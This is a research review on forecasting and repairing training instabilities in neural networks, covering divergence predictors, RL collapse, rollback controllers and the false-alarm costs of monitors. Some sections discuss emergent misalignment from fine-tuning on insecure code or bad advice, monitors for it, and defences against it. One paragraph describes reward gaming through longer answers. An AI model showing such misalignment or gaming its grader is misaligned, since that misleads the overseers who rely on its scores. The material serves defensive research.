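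A high loss partway through training is also a poor guide to the final model's performance. The OLMo 2 team trained versions with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0012. The higher rates eventually gave a worse loss, but once the team had lowered every rate to zero, all the versions had the same training loss and benchmark averages within two points of one another. A run at 0.003 had several spikes from which it did not fully recover. The team quickly abandoned it, so nobody knows how it would have ended.

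Evidence from large runs generally has this problem, because engineers rewind after the spikes that worry them most and the spikes left in a finished run are mostly mild. To find out whether a spike does lasting harm, researchers would have to train one model through the spike, train another from the last checkpoint before it while avoiding the spike, and compare the two final models on the same tests. The runs described here did not include that comparison.

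### Forecasting divergence

If the weights change before the loss does, measuring them could give engineers more time. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, look at the direction that a layer amplifies most, the principal singular vector of its weight matrix. For each input to the layer, they calculate

spectral alignment = (input · principal direction) ÷ (‖input‖ × ‖principal direction‖)

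In a healthy layer, some inputs align positively with this direction and others negatively. For example, alignments of 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 average zero. If they become −0.3, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, the average is −0.2, and the layer pushes every input the same way. Qiu and colleagues use a simplified network without attention to argue that each update then strengthens the amplification, until the activations and gradients explode.

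The researchers reproduced two failures. In a small GPT-2 model trained in low precision, the loss exploded at about step 11,000. The average alignment in one attention layer had fallen below −0.2 by step 6,671, more than 4,300 steps earlier. The size of the layer's weights looked abnormal from about step 8,000, some 3,000 steps before the explosion. In a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, the loss exploded at about step 647, and the alignment had reached about −0.2 by step 76. In both cases, the alignment in the matching stable run stayed close to zero.

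More familiar signals were less useful as warnings. The gradients of the affected weights shrank as the first failure approached. A largest activation of 20 was normal in one model but a sign of failure in the other, so a single threshold would not have worked for both.

These are among the longest lead times for any warning of divergence, but they come from two failing runs and two stable ones, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Qiu and colleagues also knew which layer to watch in each run, because they had already traced the failure to it. A developer would have to watch every layer, and watching dozens of layers creates many more chances of a false alarm. In the Qwen experiment, the failing run had five times the learning rate of the stable one, so its larger steps might partly explain the alignment.

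PolyPythias describes a different kind of warning, which comes from the model's weights. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint's weights with statistics such as their overall size and spread, then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs moved through the states in order, but the two outlier runs entered one state too soon, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one.

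The time a run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final performance among the ten largest models. The fit used five counts to explain ten results, two of them from outliers, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. Predictions became reliable only after 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of training, when stopping would save little. The method also compares each run with runs of same-sized models that used different seeds, so it would not suit a developer with only one run.

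Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, try to forecast divergence before training starts. Their method, RKSP, works like this:

1. Pass a set of inputs through the untrained network and record the internal values before and after each layer.
2. Rescale these values, and find the linear map that best turns "before" into "after".
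3. Calculate the map's eigenvalues, which show how much it stretches or shrinks different patterns.
4. Find the share of eigenvalues with a size between 0.90 and 1.05.

A layer with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves the matching pattern in a disturbance, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten such layers, whereas layers with an eigenvalue of 1 preserve all of it. Kim and colleagues therefore expect a network with a large share of eigenvalues near 1 to be at risk of unstable training when the learning rate is high.

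In their main test, on a task of recalling pairs of items, this share predicted divergence with a ROC-AUC of 0.995. The test covered 214 runs with six designs, five of which included some form of normalisation. None of the 130 runs with normalisation diverged, while 81 of the 84 without it did. A developer could therefore have forecast nearly every result by asking whether the network had normalisation layers. From those counts, that simple rule would catch every divergence, raise three false alarms and have a ROC-AUC of 0.989:

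| Predictor | When available | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RKSP's share of eigenvalues near 1 | Before training | 0.995 |
| Whether the network lacks normalisation | Before training | 0.989 |
| Number of loss spikes | After 500 steps | 0.758 |
| Variance of the gradient | After 100 steps | 0.702 |
| Size of the first gradient | After 1 step | 0.621 |

The difference between the top two rows is well within the statistical uncertainty. The third row shows that early loss spikes predict divergence, but not well. Kim and colleagues counted a run as diverged if its loss passed 50 or its gradient norm passed 500 at any step, so a run that recovered from a large enough catapult would also count.

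Almost all large language models have normalisation layers, so a useful forecast needs to predict which normalised models will diverge. Kim and colleagues trained normalised models of 25 to 125 million parameters on real text, and 11 of 72 runs diverged. Adding a penalty that moves eigenvalues away from the risky range cut this to 3 of 72. These runs would be a much harder test of the forecast, but the figure of 0.995 does not come from them.

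### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model produces its own training data, after one bad update it may write worse answers and then learn from them. A disturbance that pretraining would recover from can therefore make reinforcement learning fail.

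In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well different algorithms withstand a disturbance. They trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah and briefly raised the learning rate partway through. Performance collapsed and never recovered with PPO, which learns only from recent attempts, but training continued with SAC and TD3, which also learn from a store of older attempts. All three had performed about equally well before the spike, so good performance did not show how fragile the training was.

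SAC's store of older experience is a plausible reason for the difference, since it still holds good attempts after a bad update. But SAC can also train less steadily than PPO. In *Reinforcement learning-based dynamic cleaning scheduling framework for solar energy system* (2026), where the task was to decide when to clean solar panels, PPO trained smoothly while SAC's reward fluctuated a great deal and peaked lower. The paper suggests that, in such a random environment, old experience may no longer match the system's current behaviour. So the algorithm whose reward fluctuates more is not necessarily the one whose training would collapse after a shock.

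Zhang and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of collapse. They trained a small network on records of undisturbed runs, including gradients, losses and the optimiser's state, and measured how far a disturbed run departed from the normal pattern. Runs that collapsed departed from this pattern before their performance fell. But the researchers had caused the disturbances, so an early departure may only show that a disturbance had occurred. They describe the result as retrospective and do not claim that it can predict collapse.

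A language model's performance can collapse within a few training updates. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) reports training runs on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In a run using GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, average reward fell from 0.567 at step 21 to 0.199 at step 23. An alternative called P3O stayed stable, but an extension of P3O reached a reward of 0.673 within 16 steps and then collapsed to 0.012 by step 24. The researchers could not identify the cause.

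By step 21, GRPO's reward had already fallen well below its peak of 0.697. That drop could have served as a warning, but it came only a couple of steps before the worst of the fall, and reward often dips in runs that recover.

Engineers also watch entropy, which measures how varied the model's outputs are. If a model chooses between two answers with equal probability, the entropy is 0.69. If it chooses one of them 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.06. Once entropy is close to zero, the model keeps writing the same answer and has no better ones to learn from. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that a higher learning rate in PPO training made entropy fall faster and accuracy rise faster, but accuracy also fluctuated more. Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, so a fall is only worrying if accuracy has stopped improving or the model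 still has alternatives worth exploring.

A less visible cause of instability is that developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them. The programs round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for each token. If one program's probability is 0.1% higher for every token, its probability for a 1,000-token answer is about 2.7 times as high. The training program may then adjust the model using a probability far from the one the answer was generated with. Developers can measure this difference at every training step, without waiting for the reward to change.

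These instabilities are failures to optimise, and they eventually appear in the reward. Reinforcement learning can also fail to generalise while the reward keeps rising. For example, if the grader tends to favour long answers, the model can get a higher reward by writing longer answers without solving more problems. Its entropy may decline gently and its gradients may stay small, because the training is working as designed. To detect this failure, a developer has to test the model on new questions with a grader that does not share the same weakness.

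## Which interventions help once a warning appears?

To show that acting on a warning helps, a study has to compare it with three alternatives: doing nothing, applying the same treatment from the start of the run, and applying it at a fixed or random time. In an invented example, a network scores 70% if nobody intervenes and 75% if the developer lowers the learning rate after a warning. If lowering the rate at a random time also gives 75%, the five-point gain came from the lower rate, and the developer could have ignored the warning. If using the lower rate from the start gives 76%, waiting for the warning lowered the score by one point.

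Few studies make all three comparisons. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) comes closest, with runs that had no intervention, a reset at a fixed epoch, or a gentler version of the treatment throughout. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Barak Or, 2026) and *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) mainly compare their interventions with doing nothing. Other researchers apply their treatments only from the start, so their results show whether a treatment works, but not whether it would still work after a warning.

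### Actions that are easy to undo

A false alarm does little harm if the developer can undo the response. Saving an extra checkpoint only takes up storage. The developer can also branch the run when the warning appears, treating one copy and leaving the other alone. This doubles the computing for as long as both copies run, but the developer can return to the untreated copy if the warning was false. The untreated copy also shows what would have happened without the treatment.

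A monitor that needs little compute can also trigger an evaluation that needs much more. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* designs its alarm for this purpose. To measure emergent misalignment properly, researchers collect a model's answers to many questions and use another model to grade them. The monitor only runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and averages its internal activations. It measures how far this average has moved from the original model's along seven directions, such as honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, and uses the result to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers.

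Of the 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The published error rates imply that the monitor missed about 4 of these and raised about 5 false alarms. A developer who ran the full evaluation only after an alarm would have run it on about 218 checkpoints instead of 468. But the researchers first had to calibrate the monitor with full evaluations of 624 checkpoints from other runs, so it saves work only for someone who fine-tunes the same models many times.

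If the evaluation confirms the problem, the simplest response is to return to an earlier checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured how much of the intended skill this would cost. They fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code, a standard way of producing emergent misalignment. For each model that became misaligned, they found the last checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than a twin trained on secure code:

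| Last safe step (of 40) | Model and seed | Share of the coding skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100% |
| 12 | Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% |
| 24 | Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% |
| 28 | Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% |
| 32 | Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100% |
| 36 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% |

Five of the seven runs kept at least 90% of the skill. Stopping every run at step 8 would presumably have kept them all safe, but the slower learners would have ended with much less skill. The last safe step also differed between two seeds of the same model, so a good warning could do better than a fixed stopping time. Schreiber and Goldstein did not test such a warning, because they chose the safe checkpoints afterwards, using the full evaluation and the twin models.

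Early stopping worked less well when the training data were closer to the unwanted behaviour. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became broadly misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. None learned 90% of it without becoming misaligned.

The researchers also tried an intervention that needs no warning. They could not access checkpoints of GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default from the start. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding skill.

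### Automatic rollback

Engineers who rewind a pretraining run after a loss spike usually make the decision themselves. Or's controller makes it after every step. It treats the new weights as a proposal, measures their average loss on a probe set of 16 held-out examples, and calculates what Or calls the innovation:

innovation = probe loss after the step − running average of earlier probe losses

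If the innovation is no higher than a threshold, the controller accepts the step and updates the average. Otherwise, it rejects the step and restores the last accepted state. For example, with a running average of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.5, it would accept a step with a probe loss of 1.35 and reject one with a probe loss of 4.2.

The controller restores the optimiser's internal state along with the weights, because otherwise one enormous gradient would stay in Adam's running averages and distort later steps. Using held-out examples avoids much of the jitter in the training loss. Or reports that a simpler rule based on training loss reacted late and often raised false alarms.

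The tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer that predicted the next character in a text. Each run lasted 250 steps, and Or repeated each experiment with 20 seeds. To inject a failure, the software multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps, starting at step 120. Without the controller, the probe loss jumped and then recovered slowly, with large differences between seeds. With the controller, the peak was lower and recovery was faster. The controller rarely rejected steps outside the injected failure.

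Injected failures like this are easier to handle than natural ones. The disturbance was sudden and huge, so it stood out from normal training. A gradual failure might never trigger the controller, because the running average would rise with the loss. If the probe loss climbs by 0.01 at every step, and each new measurement moves the running average a tenth of the way towards it, the innovation settles at 0.1. That is well below a threshold of 0.5, although the loss is rising by 1 every hundred steps.

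The cause of the injected failure also disappeared after ten steps, whatever the controller did. If the learning rate is too high or the weights have drifted into a bad region, the next step from the restored state may fail too. The controller would then keep rejecting steps, and the run would stall until somebody changed the settings.

Or's tests did not compare the controller with gradient clipping from the start of the run, which might have prevented most of the damage from multiplying the gradients by 300. The controller could also block a helpful catapult. The tests measured recovery only over a short run, so they do not show whether the controller makes the model generalise better.

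### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a harder test, because it happens without anyone injecting a failure and the training loss does not reveal it. It occurs in adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to resist adversarial examples. These are pictures with tiny changes that cause the network to give a wrong answer. During training, the software attacks each picture before the network learns from it. The fastest attack, called FGSM, takes a single step:

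attacked picture = picture + ε × sign of the gradient

The gradient here shows how the loss would change with each pixel value. The attack raises or lowers each value, whichever increases the loss, by the largest change allowed, ε, which is often 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A stronger attack, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Training against PGD takes much longer, so developers want single-step training to work.

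In one of Pan's single-step runs, accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch, although the network still resisted the single-step attack it was training on. Its gradients had become misleading, so a single step no longer found the changes that would fool it. In a repeat with more frequent checkpoints, accuracy on ordinary pictures rose during the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this sudden collapse from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines gradually.

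A developer can detect the collapse by running the stronger attack on a small sample, such as one mini-batch of training pictures. With 128 pictures, a fall in accuracy from 45% to 0.5% is a drop from about 58 correct answers to one or none. An attack that is too weak can miss the collapse. When Pan used a three-step attack, measured accuracy rose to 86% as the network collapsed.

There is also a short warning before the collapse. Pan measured the cosine of the angle between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under the PGD attack fell only afterwards. An epoch had about 380 batches, so a developer who checked once an epoch could easily miss the warning.

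In two runs, the cosine also showed signs of critical slowing down. Over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, its variance grew at least 150-fold, and the correlation between successive values rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Pan found similar signs in the accuracy curves of only 3 of 11 collapsing runs, with accuracy measured once per epoch.

Pan's intervention follows a drop in accuracy. At each training step, the software moves a running average of the weights 0.05% of the way towards their current values. After each epoch, it runs the ten-step attack on 1,000 validation pictures. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the software replaces the current weights with the average. The average changes so slowly that it still mostly reflects the network before the collapse.

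Pan chose 8 points because accuracy in healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6. Pan then tried several responses on a seed that collapsed. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

| Response | Final accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Reset after a drop of more than 8 points | 50.6% |
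| Reset after a drop of more than 10 points | 7.9% |
| Reset at epoch 18, without a warning | 50.0% |

The 10-point threshold delayed the reset by one epoch, and by then the average contained too much of the damaged network to rescue the run. With this averaging rule, damaged weights make up about 17% of the average after one epoch and about 32% after two.

The reset at epoch 18 worked almost as well as the reset after a warning, but Pan chose that epoch knowing when the seed would collapse. A reset at a random epoch would have been a fairer comparison. Regular resets might also work, since unnecessary ones did little harm. With a threshold of only 3 points, three runs had two to five unnecessary resets each and still scored between 49.9% and 50.5%. Pulling the weights gently towards the average throughout training worked in four of five runs, but a stronger pull ruined training.

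The results are weaker evidence for resets than they look. Two of four runs collapsed without resets and none collapsed with resets enabled, but the software triggered resets in only one of those four. Another seed that had collapsed survived with monitoring switched on, even though no reset took place. Chance must explain that difference, since small changes to the software can alter which seeds collapse.

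The monitor would also have missed that seed's earlier collapse, because accuracy under attack stayed high on the validation images while it fell on the test images. The resets could not fix ordinary FGSM training, where the average deteriorates along with the weights.

Developers can also try to prevent the collapse. Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed in 2020 that the attack should start from a random point near the original picture. In the same year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced GradAlign, which penalises a network if its gradients point in different directions at neighbouring points. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared these and newer methods under the same conditions, with three seeds each. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

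| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Standard deviation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 0.3 | 33 minutes |
| Random start (2020) | 43.1% | 5.3 | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign (2020) | 48.0% | 0.6 | 94 minutes |
| LIET (2025) | 50.0% | 0.2 | 43 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 0.2 | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM scored well above zero because Pan and Yao averaged the weights and kept the checkpoint from each run that did best on attacked validation images. Going back to a good checkpoint therefore produced a usable model, but it scored about 13 points lower than one trained with LIET, which aims to prevent the failure by removing label information during training. Pan's method with resets averaged 50.5%, half a point more than LIET, but took about 40% longer.

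Preventive methods can also fail. One method from 2024 had a standard deviation of 25 points across seeds on CIFAR-10. Another, NuAT, scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaged weights reached 26.9%. Regular checks with a strong attack are therefore worthwhile even when a developer uses a preventive method.

### Penalties from the start of training

Disagreement between repeated runs often accompanies a large generalisation gap, so a developer could try to reduce it directly. Johnson and Zhang trained two networks at once, with different random choices, and gave each this loss:

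loss = ordinary loss + weight × KL divergence between the two networks' predictions

They added this penalty to methods that already performed very well. On CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labelled and 41,000 unlabelled pictures, it cut the average test error from 4.33% to 3.95%. On Food101, which contains pictures of 101 dishes, it cut the error from 6.00% to 5.77%. These gains are small but larger than the variation between runs.

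Training a second network roughly doubles the computing, but so does an alarm based on disagreement. A developer who will train two networks anyway may do better to use the penalty from the start than to wait for disagreement to rise.

A similar penalty can limit emergent misalignment by keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its starting point. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this version:

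loss = ordinary loss + 0.1 × KL divergence from the original model's predictions

They compared it with four other defences. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. Another, called inoculation prompting, instructs the model to be evil during training and leaves the instruction out afterwards. The last two mix in harmless question-and-answer examples, amounting to 5% of the original data. One picks these at random, and the other favours examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than the original model does.

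The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on harmful code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice. These are the average shares of misaligned answers over the four datasets:

| Defence | General questions | Questions on the subject of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
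| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The last column shows how much of the narrow task the model learned, so a low number means the defence also blocked the intended learning. The KL penalty nearly halved this score. Adding selected examples removed almost as much general misalignment as the best defence and left the narrow learning intact, though each score comes from a single run.

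The KL penalty did the most harm when the task contradicted what the model already knew. On algebra problems with the meanings of the operators swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but the model with the penalty scored at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the "evil" direction added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell, depending on the strength of the direction.

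Kaczér and colleagues applied every defence from the start of training, so they did not test whether a defence could reverse existing misalignment. They also cite evidence that misalignment can spread after a little training without the KL penalty. A developer who introduced the penalty after a warning might therefore have to keep it until training ends. For many tasks, mixing in 5% of selected examples from the start seems the better choice, since it adds little overhead and does not depend on a warning.

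### Changing the data during a run

When wrong labels cause memorisation, a developer could remove the suspect examples, or give them less weight, and continue the run. Forgetting events and GWA can both help find these examples. Ketha and Ramaswamy mention two methods from 2018 that select examples during training. MentorNet uses a second network to guide the first towards examples whose labels are probably correct. In Co-Teaching, two networks train side by side, and each chooses low-loss examples for the other to learn from.

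Low loss is a useful sign that a label is correct because networks tend to fit correct labels first. Once a network has memorised the wrong labels, their loss is low too, so selection has to begin before then. A warning that appears only when memorisation is well under way would be too late, unless the developer also returned to an earlier checkpoint.

Shortcuts need nearly the opposite treatment. A set of 1,000 pictures of stars and moons might contain 950 with the shapes in their usual corners and correct labels, 30 with the shapes in the opposite corners, and 20 with the usual layout but wrong labels. A network that has learned only the positions will have a high loss on both the 30 pictures with swapped corners and the 20 with wrong labels.

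Removing all 50 pictures would remove every example that contradicts the shortcut, but giving them more weight would teach the network 20 wrong labels. Somebody has to look at the pictures to separate the mislabelled ones from the correctly labelled ones, which is easy for 50 pictures but impractical for 50,000.

The best time to look for examples that break a shortcut is probably early in training. Networks often learn the shortcut before the intended rule, as happened with the language models Qin and colleagues trained on their original dataset. Later, the network may memorise these exceptions too, and their loss will no longer stand out.

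This approach fails if the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, as in the original experiment with stars and moons. The developer then has to find or create some. Adding them halfway through a run might work less well than including them from the start, because the network will already have learned the shortcut.

### Replacing weights at epoch 40

Ketha and Ramaswamy tried to repair networks that were memorising wrong labels by rebuilding only the final layer and leaving the data unchanged. They chose this layer because such a network's internal representations may still separate the true classes fairly well even when its answers are poor. For each class, they took the last hidden layer's activations for all training examples with that label, found the main direction of these activations, and used it as that class's weights in the new final layer.

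This can work even when many labels are wrong. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the researchers replace 80% of the labels with random ones, some of which will be correct by chance. About 28% of the pictures labelled "cat" will then show cats, and each of the other nine classes will make up about 8%. If the classes point in clearly different directions, the main direction for that label will still be the one for cats.

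Ketha and Ramaswamy trained several kinds of network on noisy labels for 40 epochs, replaced the final layer's weights, and continued training on the same data for another 60 epochs. Test accuracy typically rose at once, but in many cases it then fell again. It usually stayed above the accuracy of the run without the replacement. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, however, the two runs soon had almost the same accuracy, and a simpler network trained with 80% of its labels randomised ended up less accurate than without the replacement. The gain lasted best in convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits or clothing with low or moderate label noise. Each result comes from a single run.

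The wrong labels were still in the data, so the network could keep memorising them after the replacement. Making the replacement at the end of training avoids this. When Ketha and Ramaswamy tested it without further training, it improved accuracy at nearly every late epoch for most of the networks, though it often reduced ResNet-18's accuracy at lower noise levels. A repair made at the end needs no warning during training. A developer who had saved earlier checkpoints might not need the repair, because the information in the networks' representations mostly peaked early in training, at about the same time as test accuracy.

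## How often would a warning be wrong, and what would that cost?

A developer can test the model before deciding whether to repair it at the end of training. Stopping a run means acting before that test, so if the warning was wrong, the developer loses a good model.

### How many warnings are right?

How often a warning is wrong depends on the share of runs that fail, as well as on the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 runs and 5% of them fail. The monitor has a recall of 93.4%, which Naik and colleagues measured on one of their networks, and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches about 47 of the 50 failing runs but also flags about 48 of the 950 good ones. About half of its warnings are therefore wrong, even though it classifies roughly 95% of all runs correctly.

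If 20% of the runs fail, the same monitor gives about 187 right warnings and 40 wrong ones. This table adds two other monitors:

| Monitor | Share of runs that fail | Right warnings | Wrong warnings | Chance of failure after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 93.4%, false alarms 5% | 5% | 47 | 48 | 50% |
| Recall 93.4%, false alarms 5% | 20% | 187 | 40 | 82% |
| Recall 93.4%, false alarms 2.4% | 5% | 47 | 23 | 67% |
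| Recall 93.4%, false alarms 2.4% | 20% | 187 | 19 | 91% |
| Recall 41%, false alarms 20% | 5% | 21 | 190 | 10% |
| Recall 41%, false alarms 20% | 20% | 82 | 160 | 34% |

The middle two rows use the false-alarm rate that Naik and colleagues' results imply. The last two come from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected 682 real training runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its forecasters used the first 20% of a run to predict the rest, and none could reliably identify failing runs in advance. At a false-alarm rate of one in five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures and saved on average a fifth of a failing run's budget. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, that would save the equivalent of ten full runs and flag 190 healthy ones.

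The shares of failing runs in the table are assumptions, but 5% is realistic for at least one collection. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) reports that 219 of its runs (4.4%) were unstable. In 96% of these the loss exploded in the first epoch, and a simple rule could have stopped 121 of them in that epoch with no false alarms. So false alarms are avoidable when the failure is obvious, but a developer hardly needs a forecast for those runs.

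Monitors also differ in how much not getting a warning lowers the chance of failure. If 5% of runs fail, a run that the first monitor in the table does not flag has a 0.4% chance of failing, compared with 3.7% for a run that Zhao and colleagues' best monitor does not flag.

Many monitors check a run at every step, so they have far more chances to be wrong. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through this problem for software that detects computer break-ins. In its example, a small office produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. A detector that catches all 20 and gives a false alarm on only one ordinary record in 100,000 still raises about ten false alarms a day, a third of all its alarms. Axelsson expected that if false alarms were frequent, the person in charge would learn to ignore every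 alarm. That would also undermine Naik and colleagues' suggestion that a person should review each warning before anyone stops a run.

*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tests warnings of slingshot spikes in a small transformer. A rule that used only the training loss caught all 23 spikes, with 2.34 false alarms per 10,000 updates. At that rate, there would be nearly two false alarms in a run of 8,000 updates and more than 200 in a run of a million.

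### When is it worth stopping?

Let p be the probability that the run fails, given the warning. Let V be the value of a successful model and C the cost of finishing the run. A developer who continues pays C and gets V with probability 1 − p. A developer who stops pays nothing more and gets nothing. Stopping is therefore better when

(1 − p) × V < C

This calculation excludes money already spent, because stopping would not recover it. If p is near one half, stopping is worthwhile only if V is below about twice C. A developer who expects the model to be worth three times C should therefore ignore a warning that is right half the time.

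This rule assumes that a good model, once lost, is lost for good. Often the developer could train another. If a full run costs T and fails with probability q, a good model costs T ÷ (1 − q) on average, and that is all a developer loses by stopping a good run. This replacement cost then takes the place of V in the rule. Here are the results for a run that costs 100, a model worth 300 and an ordinary failure rate of 5%, which makes the replacement cost about 105:

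| Part of the run completed | Remaining cost | Stop if p is above (no replacement) | Stop if p is above (new run possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 70% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 83.3% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 96.7% | 90.5% |

An early warning can justify stopping a run even if it is much less certain than a late one. The last column assumes that the failure happened by chance and that a delay does no harm. If the settings or the data caused the failure, the new run will probably fail too.

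A cheap check changes the answer more than a better monitor would. Suppose the developer responds to a warning with a test that costs K and shows whether the run is really failing, and stops only if it is. Compared with simply finishing the run, the developer pays K and avoids paying C with probability p, so the test is worthwhile when

p × C > K

V drops out because the developer loses no good runs. With a remaining cost of 90 and a p of 10%, the developer can still spend up to 9 on the test, so even the monitor that was wrong nine times out of ten could be useful. Real tests also make mistakes, so V never drops out entirely.

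*K2-V2* describes monitoring software that responds more strongly when an alarm is more certain. The alarm is triggered when recent losses stay above one threshold and reach a second, higher one, so a high but steady loss does not trigger it. The software only messages the team when the loss meets lower thresholds over a shorter window, but also restarts the job automatically when it meets stricter thresholds over a longer window.

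### Why published error rates look too good

Researchers often choose an alarm's threshold after seeing which runs failed. The threshold then fits the accidents of those runs, and the error rates get worse on new ones. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* sets thresholds on one group of runs and tests them on another, which makes it possible to measure how much worse the rates get. The limit was 2 false alarms per 10,000 updates, and the rates for three signals on the new runs were slightly higher, at 2.34, 2.44 and 2.44.

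A monitor can also achieve a high share of early warnings by chance. If failures tend to happen 90% of the way through a run, an alarm that goes off at a random moment will precede the failure nine times out of ten. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare each monitor with random alarms that have the same false-alarm budget, and credit the monitor only for doing better than they do.

The monitor for emergent misalignment in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* raised five false alarms, all in runs that later became dangerous, so a developer might well have been glad of them. It raised none in the 12 runs that stayed harmless, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate on harmless runs could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 harmless runs without a false alarm.

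A test with many failed runs also overstates a monitor's precision. Naik and colleagues' precision of 95.7% would drop to 67% if only 5% of runs failed, and to 28% if 1% did. The real figures could be higher, because their test also had many borderline runs, which are the hardest to judge.

False alarms also become more common as developers add monitors. Twenty independent monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, will together flag 18% of healthy runs. The standard correction is to require stronger evidence before each monitor raises an alarm. Wang did this and still got false alarms on a new healthy run. The correction depends on knowing how much healthy runs vary, and Wang had only two healthy runs from which to estimate this.

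Looking only at runs that failed causes a subtler error. In a Californian trial in the 1960s, an expert witness said that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the culprit's description. The prosecution treated this as the chance that the accused, who matched, was innocent. But in a population of millions, several innocent people may match. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that a similar error can occur in research on sudden collapses.

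Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions never changed, so the population was not approaching a tipping point, but in 266 simulations it collapsed by chance. They then checked the period before each collapse for rising variance and correlation, the usual signs of critical slowing down. Many of the collapsed populations showed these signs much more strongly than the simulations as a whole. To cross the threshold by chance, a population has to take many steps in the same direction in quick succession, which raises both measures.

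A researcher who collects diverged training runs and studies their last thousand steps could make the same mistake. Measuring the same signal in every run, including the healthy ones, avoids this. Healthy runs of the same kind are essential because *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show early-warning signals but never have a sudden transition.

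Two studies from November 2026, neither of them about neural networks, tested their warnings on cases without a collapse. Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026), in *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, examined a formula that forecasts when a communication network will fail by fitting accelerating oscillations to its data. The formula fitted even smooth curves with no oscillations almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). A test that counted the oscillations it found wrongly accepted 60% of samples of pure noise. Adding three statistical checks cut false positives to zero on five kinds of control data, but the formula then gave no warning in any of 12 simulated collapses, because those collapses had no such oscillations.

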